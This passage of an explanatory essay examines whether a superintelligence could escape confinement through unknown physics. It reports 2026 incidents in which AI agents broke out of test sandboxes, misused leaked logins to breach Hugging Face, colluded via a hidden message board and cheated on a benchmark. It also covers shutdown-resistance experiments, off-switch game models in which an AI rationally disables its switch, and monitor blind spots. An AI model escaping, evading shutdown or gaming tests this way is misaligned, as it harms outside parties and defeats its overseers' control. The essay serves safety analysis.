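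One objection to this method is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They cancel out less neatly for unknown physics. It might help an AI's guards as easily as the AI, but the AI would be looking for effects that help it escape.

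*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection by pointing out that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair reply about AI risk as a whole, but it doesn't apply to the share that comes from undiscovered laws, for which nobody has a well-founded number. The formula only shows how such a number would matter.

### What the record leaves out

The famous cases are a biased sample for estimating how often unknown effects have defeated careful engineers. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, and Bravo is famous because it went so wrong. Far fewer people have heard of Koon, a test five weeks later that produced only about a tenth of its predicted yield.

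When a safety margin works, there is usually no record of it. An engineer who makes a beam twice as strong as her calculations require may never learn that it once carried a load she hadn't thought of. The record is also biased in the other direction, because a mistake that killed everyone would leave nobody to report it.

Even the explanations of famous cases are unreliable. Ord and colleagues used the lithium-7 case as their example of an inadequate model. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the Large Hadron Collider, repeated the example but described a different lithium-7 reaction. Nielsen corrected another of his examples, the Comet jet airliner crashes, after a reader told him that square windows had not caused them.

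Ord and colleagues give Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as an example of an inadequate theory. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age. Most of the error came from his assumption that the Earth's interior is too rigid to flow. His former assistant John Perry pointed this out in 1895, a year before Becquerel discovered radioactivity. Yet the usual explanation is that nobody knew about radioactivity, which heats the rock from inside. People may blame unknown physics too often because it makes a better story than a bad assumption.

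The record could also make engineers too confident about AI, because it mostly covers dealings with nature. Xenon did not adapt when the Hanford engineers loaded more fuel. A hostile AI would look for hazards its keepers had left no margin for, as the Bikini planners had left none for fallout. In Ord and colleagues' formula, such a search raises the chance of failure given an unsound safety argument. If that chance is nine in ten instead of one in ten, the total risk in the example rises to about nine in ten thousand.

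Most engineers could also try again. The Hanford team watched the reactor stop, worked out why and restarted it. If a superintelligence escaped, the people trying to contain it might not get a second chance.

### Ships, guns and an eclipse

People who expect a superintelligence to win by unknown means often cite wars between unequal societies, as Yudkowsky and Soares do with their example of Aztec warriors. These wars are better evidence than the xenon case in one respect, because they involved intelligent opponents who looked for weaknesses, but people also choose them selectively.

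In June 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spanish out of their capital and killed hundreds of them. Hernán Cortés took the city a year later with tens of thousands of local allies, after smallpox had killed much of its population. Guns and steel helped him, but he did not understand the smallpox any better than the Aztecs did. In tropical Africa, disease worked against the side with better weapons, as malaria and other illnesses kept most European forces near the coasts for about four centuries. The Norse, who had iron weapons, gave up on settling North America around the year 1000. According to the sagas, this was partly because they were attacked by people who had no iron weapons.

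Weaker societies also learned quickly when they had time. At Gate Pā in New Zealand in 1864, Māori fighters sat out a heavy British bombardment in underground shelters and then drove back the assault. By then Māori had fought with and against muskets for decades and had designed their forts accordingly. The British still won the wider war and took much Māori land. So a large advantage in technology often decides a conflict, even when the other side understands the weapons well.

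But these invaders were not confined, and they arrived with ships, weapons and supplies. The stories are therefore better evidence about a loosely confined AI than about one in a sealed computer.

Christopher Columbus was once in a position closer to the sealed computer's. In 1504 he was stranded on Jamaica with rotten ships, and the islanders had stopped bringing his crew food. He knew from an almanac that a lunar eclipse was coming soon, so he told them that his god would darken the Moon in anger. By the Spaniards' own account, the eclipse terrified the islanders and they brought food again.

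Columbus used knowledge of astronomy that the islanders lacked, and it worked because they could hear him and had something he needed. But it could not get him off the island. He waited another four months for a ship, which came because he had earlier sent men by canoe to fetch help. Anyone could have kept him on Jamaica by guarding the canoes, without knowing any astronomy.

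## What the containment failures of 2026 exploited

AI systems escaped from test environments several times in 2026, so we can study real escapes as well as analogies with Columbus and the Aztecs. These systems were far from superintelligent. As far as the published accounts show, they used ordinary gaps such as software flaws and exposed passwords, rather than science unknown to humans.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

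The best-documented escape happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that fetched it from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in this service and used it to reach the internet themselves. They also used it to post messages to each other, although OpenAI meant them to work alone.

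On the message board, one agent shared 14 sets of login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent had found them on the public internet. Using these logins and some previously undiscovered flaws in Hugging Face's software, the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already worked out the correct answer by cheating. But some had read online that the test also checked the method behind each answer, and many kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

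These agents got out without persuading any gatekeepers, though writers from Vinge to Bostrom had worried that gatekeepers would be gullible. When one agent suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering.

People contributed by missing the signs. One team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI also had software to monitor agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July, nearly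 eight weeks after one of them first reached the internet.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July. The account of May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, though the security company CrowdStrike helped check its findings.

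### Software flaws, misconfigured tests and a leaky filter

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had reached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, though this count does not show what kind of gap the systems used. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India. By November a press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

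Neither of OpenAI's public accounts of the July breach describes an effect unknown to science. A misconfigured test and a leaky network filter are also familiar security gaps.

Some of the flaws exploited in July were unknown to the software's makers. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day, because the makers have had no days to repair it. A zero-day is an unknown consequence of known rules rather than an unknown law. People wrote every line of the software but, as with Karl Sims's simulator, had not noticed everything it allowed.

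The breach therefore supports the milder versions of the premise that reality contains routes that the designers' model omits. It also shows that present-day AI can find and use such routes from inside a sandbox. However, this sandbox was much less isolated than the sealed computer that Armstrong and Bostrom discussed. OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" in its first disclosure, on 21 July, but the environment had a working connection to a service that was online.

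### Unlocked doors and undiscovered laws

If a burglar walks in through an unlocked door, the owner can't tell whether the burglar could have picked the lock, because a skilled lockpicker would have used the door too. Similarly, people should expect an AI to try the easier routes first, whether or not they believe there are unknown scientific laws it could use.

Bayes' theorem makes this comparison precise. Let U be the hypothesis that an AI could escape from a computer by using an undiscovered law, and let E be the evidence that every escape investigators traced in 2026 relied on ordinary gaps. Then

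odds of U after seeing E = odds of U before × P(E|U) / P(E|not U).

If no such law exists, every escape must use something else, so P(E|not U) is 100%. If one exists, E was still very likely, because a present-day system would find a badly protected server long before it found new physics. Suppose P(E|U) is 99%. Someone who gave U a 5% chance before the incidents should now give it about 4.95%.

Investigators can also trace only what their records show. An escape through an unknown effect might not appear in a computer's logs, which pushes P(E|U) even closer to 1. The lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence against such an escape, though this is no reason to believe one has happened.

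An escape that remained unexplained after operators had closed every known route would be much more informative. Suppose such an escape had a 10% chance if U were true and a 0.5% chance if U were false. It would then multiply the odds of U by 20, raising a 5% belief in U to about 51%. The 0.5% should not be much smaller, because people often fail to fully explain even ordinary hardware, such as Thompson's circuit. If a very capable AI tried for years to leave a well-sealed computer and failed, that would be evidence against U.

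The incidents are much stronger evidence about AI companies' everyday safeguards. A year like 2026 was perhaps 90% likely if those safeguards commonly have gaps that current systems can find, and perhaps 5% likely if they are generally sound. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now be about 95% confident that the gaps are common. These figures are illustrative, but any reasonable choice gives a far larger change in confidence than in the case of unknown laws.

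### Fixable mistakes, or a sign of worse to come

Someone who doubts the argument from unknown science can read the incidents as mistakes that companies now know how to fix. Some of OpenAI's later tests support this reading. The company had left many of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. When it repeated the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

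OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the investigation, so good performance on this breach doesn't show that it would catch a different one. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when a company runs many tests. If the chance of a break-in fell from 20% to 0.2% per attempt, one independent attempt at each of the 898 tasks would still have about an 83% chance of producing at least one break-in.

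The repairs in early July test the sceptic's reading more directly. After the outage, OpenAI blocked a known route, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the software service, which incidentally wiped the message board. This closed particular gaps but kept the connection that made them dangerous. OpenAI finished the repairs on 8 July, and the agents regained internet access and rebuilt the message board the same day.

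OpenAI's later measures are broader and include network controls meant to hold even when an attacker has taken over one service. But the agent that got past the filter in September did so after OpenAI had announced these measures. Each mistake may well be fixable, but fixing the known ones has not been enough to contain the agents.

A pessimist would conclude instead that companies which miss familiar kinds of gap will certainly miss unknown ones. This is a fair judgement about the companies. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox before the agents broke out, so anyone using Ord and colleagues' formula should raise their estimate of the chance that a similar safety argument is unsound. A company that didn't follow up on its agents' messages for weeks might also ignore a strange sensor reading, even if it were the only sign of an unknown effect.

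But people's failure to notice existing gaps isn't evidence that undiscovered laws offer a way out. The pessimist needs a separate reason to think they do, and Carroll's case suggests that they probably don't. The pessimist has a stronger argument about unknown consequences, because the agents found several that the software's makers had missed.

Some repairs would work against both kinds of gap. If the sandboxes had not been connected to the software service, the agents could not have used any flaw in it, known or unknown. But the tests would have been less realistic, or people would have had to do more work to install the software in advance.

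### The debate about kill switches

The breach revived a proposal to legally require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down, which politicians usually call a kill switch. In 2024, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required a kill switch for certain powerful models. According to a California State Assembly document, the requirement would have covered only models that developers controlled. It would not have applied to copies that other people had downloaded.

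On 18 September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that gave officials until 16 November to report on whether a mandatory AI kill switch was feasible. The order did not require a switch, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

The officials' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommended letting the state order an immediate halt if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it unless a judge suspended it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

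CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut down their models in an emergency. They would also have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

None of this is binding without new legislation. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has also promised to work quickly on shutdown powers.

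Two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July breach, and a Senate bill followed in September. But the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026).

Passing a law would not by itself produce a working switch. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity. Officials might not know which building the AI was running in. Even if they did, on-site backup power could keep it running, as it did for data centres in two recent events that cut them off from the grid.

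Colgan and his co-authors think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. If the company that owned the hardware refused to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

Specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raise other difficulties with kill switches. One specialist compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally, because so many organisations run their own models and agents. He recommends that each organisation control its own agents and keep other people's out. A shutdown could also disrupt essential services that depend on the model, so officials would be reluctant to order one on uncertain evidence. An agent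 that can break out of a sandbox might also be able to disable the switch.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has a different reason for doubting that a kill switch would work in the long run. Business Today's *A kill switch won’t save us from rogue AI, tech leaders say* reports that he told CNN a superintelligence would persuade the people in charge of the switch not to use it. Vinge raised the same worry about an AI's jailers. Like the practical obstacles, this kind of persuasion requires no undiscovered physics.

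A legal power to order a shutdown would probably have made little difference in July. OpenAI could stop its own tests, and it began doing so on 19 July, the day its alert went off. For the previous eight weeks, the people who could have stopped the agents did not understand that they needed to. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

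## Safeguards that do not require foreseeing the method

An alarm that shuts down an AI works only if the AI triggers it, so the alarm's designers have to guess what an escape would look like. Researchers have proposed safeguards that don't require guessing the AI's method, but each still requires people to know something else, such as the AI's goals or the equipment it would need.

### An AI that does not want to escape

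If an AI did not want to escape its box, it would not matter how many unknown ways out there were. Motivation selection therefore looks like the ideal safeguard against unknown science, if people can make it work.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) defines a corrigible AI as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. It lets them change it or switch it off, and it doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports the damage, and any new AI it builds is also corrigible.

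Penalising bad behaviour is not enough to stop an AI from wanting to stay on. If a designer penalises lying, an AI that still wants to stay on has a reason to look for ways of influencing her that don't meet her definition of lying. A list of forbidden tricks, like a list of blocked routes, covers only what the designer foresaw. Soares and colleagues think it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot".

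Rewarding the AI for shutting down is also hard to get right. Suppose an AI expects 100 points if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its off-switch. If shutting down earns it 60 points, it expects 80 and can gain 20 by disabling the switch. If shutting down earns it 140 points, it expects 120 and can gain 20 by provoking someone into pressing the switch, perhaps by doing something alarming. If shutting down earns exactly 100 points, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch.

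*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the AI's goal. If such an AI found a way out of its box that humans didn't know about, it would use that route to reach its off-switch, so the goal acts as a tripwire even for methods nobody foresaw. The main objection is that an AI that couldn't reach the switch might threaten people until they pressed it, though the paper argues this is not so serious.

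### Deferring to people who know less

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a different reason for an AI to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot is designed to satisfy one person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait for the person to allow or block it. If the person usually blocks only bad plans, waiting gives the robot useful information.

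For example, suppose the robot thinks a plan has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If she always judged correctly, waiting would be worth 8, because she would allow the good plans and stop the bad ones. If she instead makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e.

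This falls below 4 when e is greater than one third, and the robot then expects to serve her better by disabling its switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off-switch. Adults judging a plan based on undiscovered science might be in a similar position. Someone who guesses at random is wrong half the time, which is already above the limit of one third. The limit also falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it thinks the plan has a 99% chance of being good, it does better not to wait for the decision of a person who is wrong more than about 2% of the time. People's ignorance of the science therefore weakens this safeguard too, even though it does not rely on containment.

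The human doesn't even have to make mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied a version in which she reasons perfectly but lacks some of the AI's information. In their example, an AI has code for deleting files, and only the human knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system. Only the AI knows which system the code suits. Each combination is equally likely, and running the code has these values:

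| Her system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the AI runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, but she then has no veto over half the cases. Garber and colleagues proved that if the human knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't, the AI loses nothing by never asking. Giving her more information doesn't reliably help, because in some cases it makes the AI ask less often.

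In both games, the AI ignores the human only for her own good. But a real AI might be wrong about what is good for her. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that is unsure of its goal but knows it should maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might study which drugs satisfy people most, then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out another limit: an AI with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself.

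A second AI could help people judge the plan, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that such help can lead people to repeat the AI's errors. The paper reports that people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an AI with no preference between running for a long time and a short time. It would have no reason to stop people from pressing its off-switch, however little they understood, which avoids the problem of human error. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims to prove that a small set of values is enough to make an AI corrigible in a version of Garber's game. The proof counts the off-switch as working if pressing it leads to one of a defined set of shut-down states. If that definition overlooked a copy of the AI running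 elsewhere, the switch could count as working without stopping the AI.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks researchers have not shown that dangerous AI systems would be hard to switch off. The usual argument is that staying on helps an AI achieve almost any goal. He replies that an AI may have several goals, and if one of them is human welfare, causing a catastrophe would defeat that goal. This is fair, but it doesn't cover an AI that wrongly believes its plan is safe.

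He also doubts that current experiments reveal much. In one, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models evaded shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from confusing instructions, so these tests are weak evidence about a system that understands its instructions and has its own reasons to ignore them.

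It is still an open question whether people can make an AI corrigible when it is capable enough to resist them, according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). Checking whether they have succeeded is also hard. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite an experiment in which standard safety training failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. Designers who rely on an AI's motives need to understand its mind, even if they don't need to understand the physics it might use.

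### Limiting what the AI can do

Operators can make it harder for an AI to discover an unknown effect by giving it less time, data or equipment. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests resetting the AI after every run, which would prevent some long-term plans. Thompson's search for a circuit needed about 250,000 trials of five seconds each. An AI with an hour between resets could run only 720 trials of that length. Operators could set this limit without knowing what the AI might find, but they would have to know how much time was too much, and a superintelligence might need far fewer trials than a blind search.

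These limits also make the AI less useful, because an AI without enough time to find a leak may not have enough time to find a new superconductor either. Limiting the AI's answers leads to a similar problem. Suppose researchers ask an AI that prints only "yes" or "no" to design a protein for a medicine. There are 20 common amino acids to choose from at each position, so specifying a chain of 200 takes at least 865 answers, which is tedious but possible. If the researchers then made the protein without understanding it, the narrow channel would no longer protect them.

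Armstrong proposed asking the AI only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time. People would then check perhaps a thousand of its answers, chosen at random after it had replied. This would give them a good estimate of how far to trust the AI on such questions. But the method would rule out questions that depend on science people don't have, and getting those answered is among the best reasons to want a superintelligence.

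Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe. Building nothing more capable than the AI systems of 2010 would prevent an AI catastrophe, for example, but few developers would agree to it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that overseeing today's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can also be costly and undermine the main reason for using them. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, a robot that was less sure of its goal than the evidence justified was more willing to wait for permission but less useful.

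Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not pursue goals in the world. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, which would tempt companies to use those instead. They also warn that even a superintelligent chatbot with no goals of its own might manipulate people or help someone who wanted to do harm.

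### Layers that fail together

Since every safeguard has weaknesses, engineers usually combine several. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together.

If all the layers share a blind spot, the risk can be far higher than calculated. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that an AI can use some undiscovered effect to get past all ten layers. The total risk is then about one in a thousand, ten million times higher than the figure for independent layers. Adding ten more layers with the same blind spot would hardly reduce it.

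In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson examined the practice of running several versions of a program and accepting the majority's answer. They tested whether versions written separately fail independently. The engineer Jack Ganssle writes that 27 programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and each version was tested a million times. Many versions failed on the same inputs, and the researchers rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. People tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, even when they work alone.

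Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't easily show that very reliable safeguards fail independently. If two safeguards failed together once in a billion hours, testers would wait about 114,000 years on average to see it happen.

AI systems that monitor each other may share blind spots too. Armstrong suggested putting the same question to several AIs that can't communicate, so that they could deceive people only if they all happened to tell the same lie. But Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if their errors had been random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different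 companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. All these studies measured mistakes, not attempts to deceive, and the models they tested are now old. They still suggest that buying monitors from three companies gives much less than three times the protection.

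Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail together than safeguards of the same kind. An undiscovered effect might let an AI through every barrier around it, but it would not make the AI want to leave. If the barriers and the AI's motives each had an independent one in ten chance of failing, both would fail one time in a hundred. The two are not fully independent, because a more intelligent AI may be better both at hiding its motives and at finding holes in the barriers.

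Dung and Mai compared seven ways of training AI to behave well, looking for methods with different weaknesses. The cheapest methods shared almost all their weaknesses. A better pair was debate and a technique that adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, but both could still fail if an AI behaved well in training and badly in unfamiliar situations. The comparison is based on reasoning, not experiments, and they call it exploratory.

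Safety margins also help, as the spare fuel channels did at Hanford, but each margin covers only the quantity engineers designed it for. A cage that blocks radio signals a thousand times better than necessary gives no extra protection against a signal that travels some other way.

### Guarding what an AI would need

If an AI escaped, people could still make it harder for it to do serious damage. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) discusses controls on the equipment that makes biological material, screening for dangerous viral sequences, and police and intelligence work. These measures don't depend on knowing how the AI escaped, because an AI trying to release a new virus would still need a person or machine to make it.

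Guarding a scarce ingredient is especially useful against unknown designs. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a bomb, but would not describe it. At least two people later worked out plausible home-made designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. Locking up plutonium protects people from any bomb design that needs it, including designs nobody has thought of yet.

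But people have to know which ingredients to guard. In 1930 few people would have seen any reason to guard uranium. More recently, scientists worked on some of the basic steps towards making "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of normal ones. Many of them then realised that such bacteria might evade immune systems and spread unchecked, and they publicly gave up the work. A superintelligence might find a danger like this before people did, and might need only ordinary laboratory supplies to create it.

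Broader defences depend less on lists of known threats. A good air filter traps particles of a certain size, including viruses that no screening company has heard of. Secure software would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, whatever their reason for trying. Both would be worth having even if no AI ever escaped, since they also protect against human criminals.

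Societies usually allow new technologies and fix the problems afterwards. Nielsen thinks this has worked for thousands of inventions but may be too slow for dangers that a superintelligence discovers. Experts can also dismiss a new danger until it is too late. Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen supports efforts to develop defensive technology first, but says he can't see a complete path to success.

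### Raising capability in steps

Developers could instead make AI more capable in small steps and test it at each one. They would not have to predict its methods, because they could watch what it did while it was still too weak to cause a disaster. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends a version of this for AI agents, in which people approve an agent's actions at set points, relax that requirement as the agent proves reliable, and check actions more closely when they are risky or hard to undo.

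This approach could reduce human ignorance, because a moderately capable AI might accidentally find an effect that engineers had not modelled, as Thompson's search did, and they could then study it and improve the box. Weaker systems also tend to get caught. OpenAI's agents, for example, left thousands of messages on their board in 2026, which gave investigators plenty to learn from.

The usual objection is that the first superintelligent system will be a new case. Suppose an AI wants to escape but will try only when it is likely to succeed. It will pass every test that it recognises or that offers no real chance of escape. A safe AI would pass those tests too, so passing them is no evidence that an AI is safe. Armstrong makes this point about "honey-pots", tempting resources that testers leave where the AI is forbidden to go. He thinks they are important early in development but almost useless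 against a superintelligence, which would recognise such an obvious trap.

Small steps reduce this problem, because a trusted system may still be able to judge a successor that is only slightly better. Dung and Mai warn that if capability jumps suddenly, the older system may be too weak to judge the new one. Developers can decide how much computing power to add at each step, but they can't be sure how much capability it will produce. An AI could also cross an important threshold without a large jump. If it lacks only one fact it needs for a task, learning that fact is enough, and until then it can look the same as an AI that lacks ten.

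Staged testing therefore works best against failures that grow gradually or appear early in clumsy systems. It gives much less protection against an AI that conceals its aims, or against an effect that only a superintelligence could discover.

### Not building it

Some people conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence. Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can control one indefinitely, wants developers to make narrow tools for particular problems instead. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. They want an international ban, with monitors in every large data centre. They suggest eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 as a safe limit on what anyone could run without supervision. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a milder statement calling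 for a prohibition until there is strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable.

A ban on superintelligence that worked would protect people from every unknown method, because there would be no superintelligence to use one. But the people enforcing it would need to know how close a project was to superintelligence and whether anyone was working in secret. Better algorithms would make this harder. If a superintelligence would take 256,000 chips today and better algorithms halved that number every year, it would take 8,000 chips after five years and about eight after fifteen. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want to ban research into more efficient AI methods, but that ban would be even harder to enforce.

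Armstrong thought the world was unlikely to give up AI research or accept the harsh checks a ban would need, and he expected campaigning for one to have a "tiny but real effect". He preferred working on safer designs, partly because rival groups could agree on what a safe question-answering machine should do even if they disagreed about everything else. Nielsen doubts that people could simply turn off an AI that society had come to depend on, since powerful interests would defend it, and this is a reason to decide whether to have such an AI before building it.

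Delay could also lead to more deaths, because about 60 million people die each year and a safe superintelligence might save many of them. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. Counting only people alive today, that would save about 400 million lives on average. An earlier superintelligence would have to prevent two thirds of all deaths during those ten years to save as many. But if waiting cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about 8 million lives on average, and an earlier superintelligence would save more by preventing just 2% of those deaths. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on how dangerous superintelligence is and how much safer a delay would make it.

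People who expect humans to keep control mostly dispute the danger. LeCun expects developers to fix problems as AI gradually improves. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think layers of imperfect safeguards could be good enough, and researchers working on guaranteed safe AI hope to prove that a system meets its specification. Thorstad thinks the arguments for expecting shutdown to fail need more support, though he doesn't claim that control will be easy. He also thinks some proposed solutions to the shutdown problem make AI perform much worse, so developers should know how serious the problem is before adopting them.

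Others think superintelligence is too remote or too vague to justify a ban. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change society over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. They expect ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and limited access to keep people in charge. They also think trying to restrict AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power and leave society less resilient.

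AI systems have improved quickly since then, which weakens any argument that relies on slow technical progress. Slow adoption could still give people time to respond to ordinary AI products, but it would protect them less from an AI that escaped during testing, as OpenAI's agents did, before any customer had adopted it.
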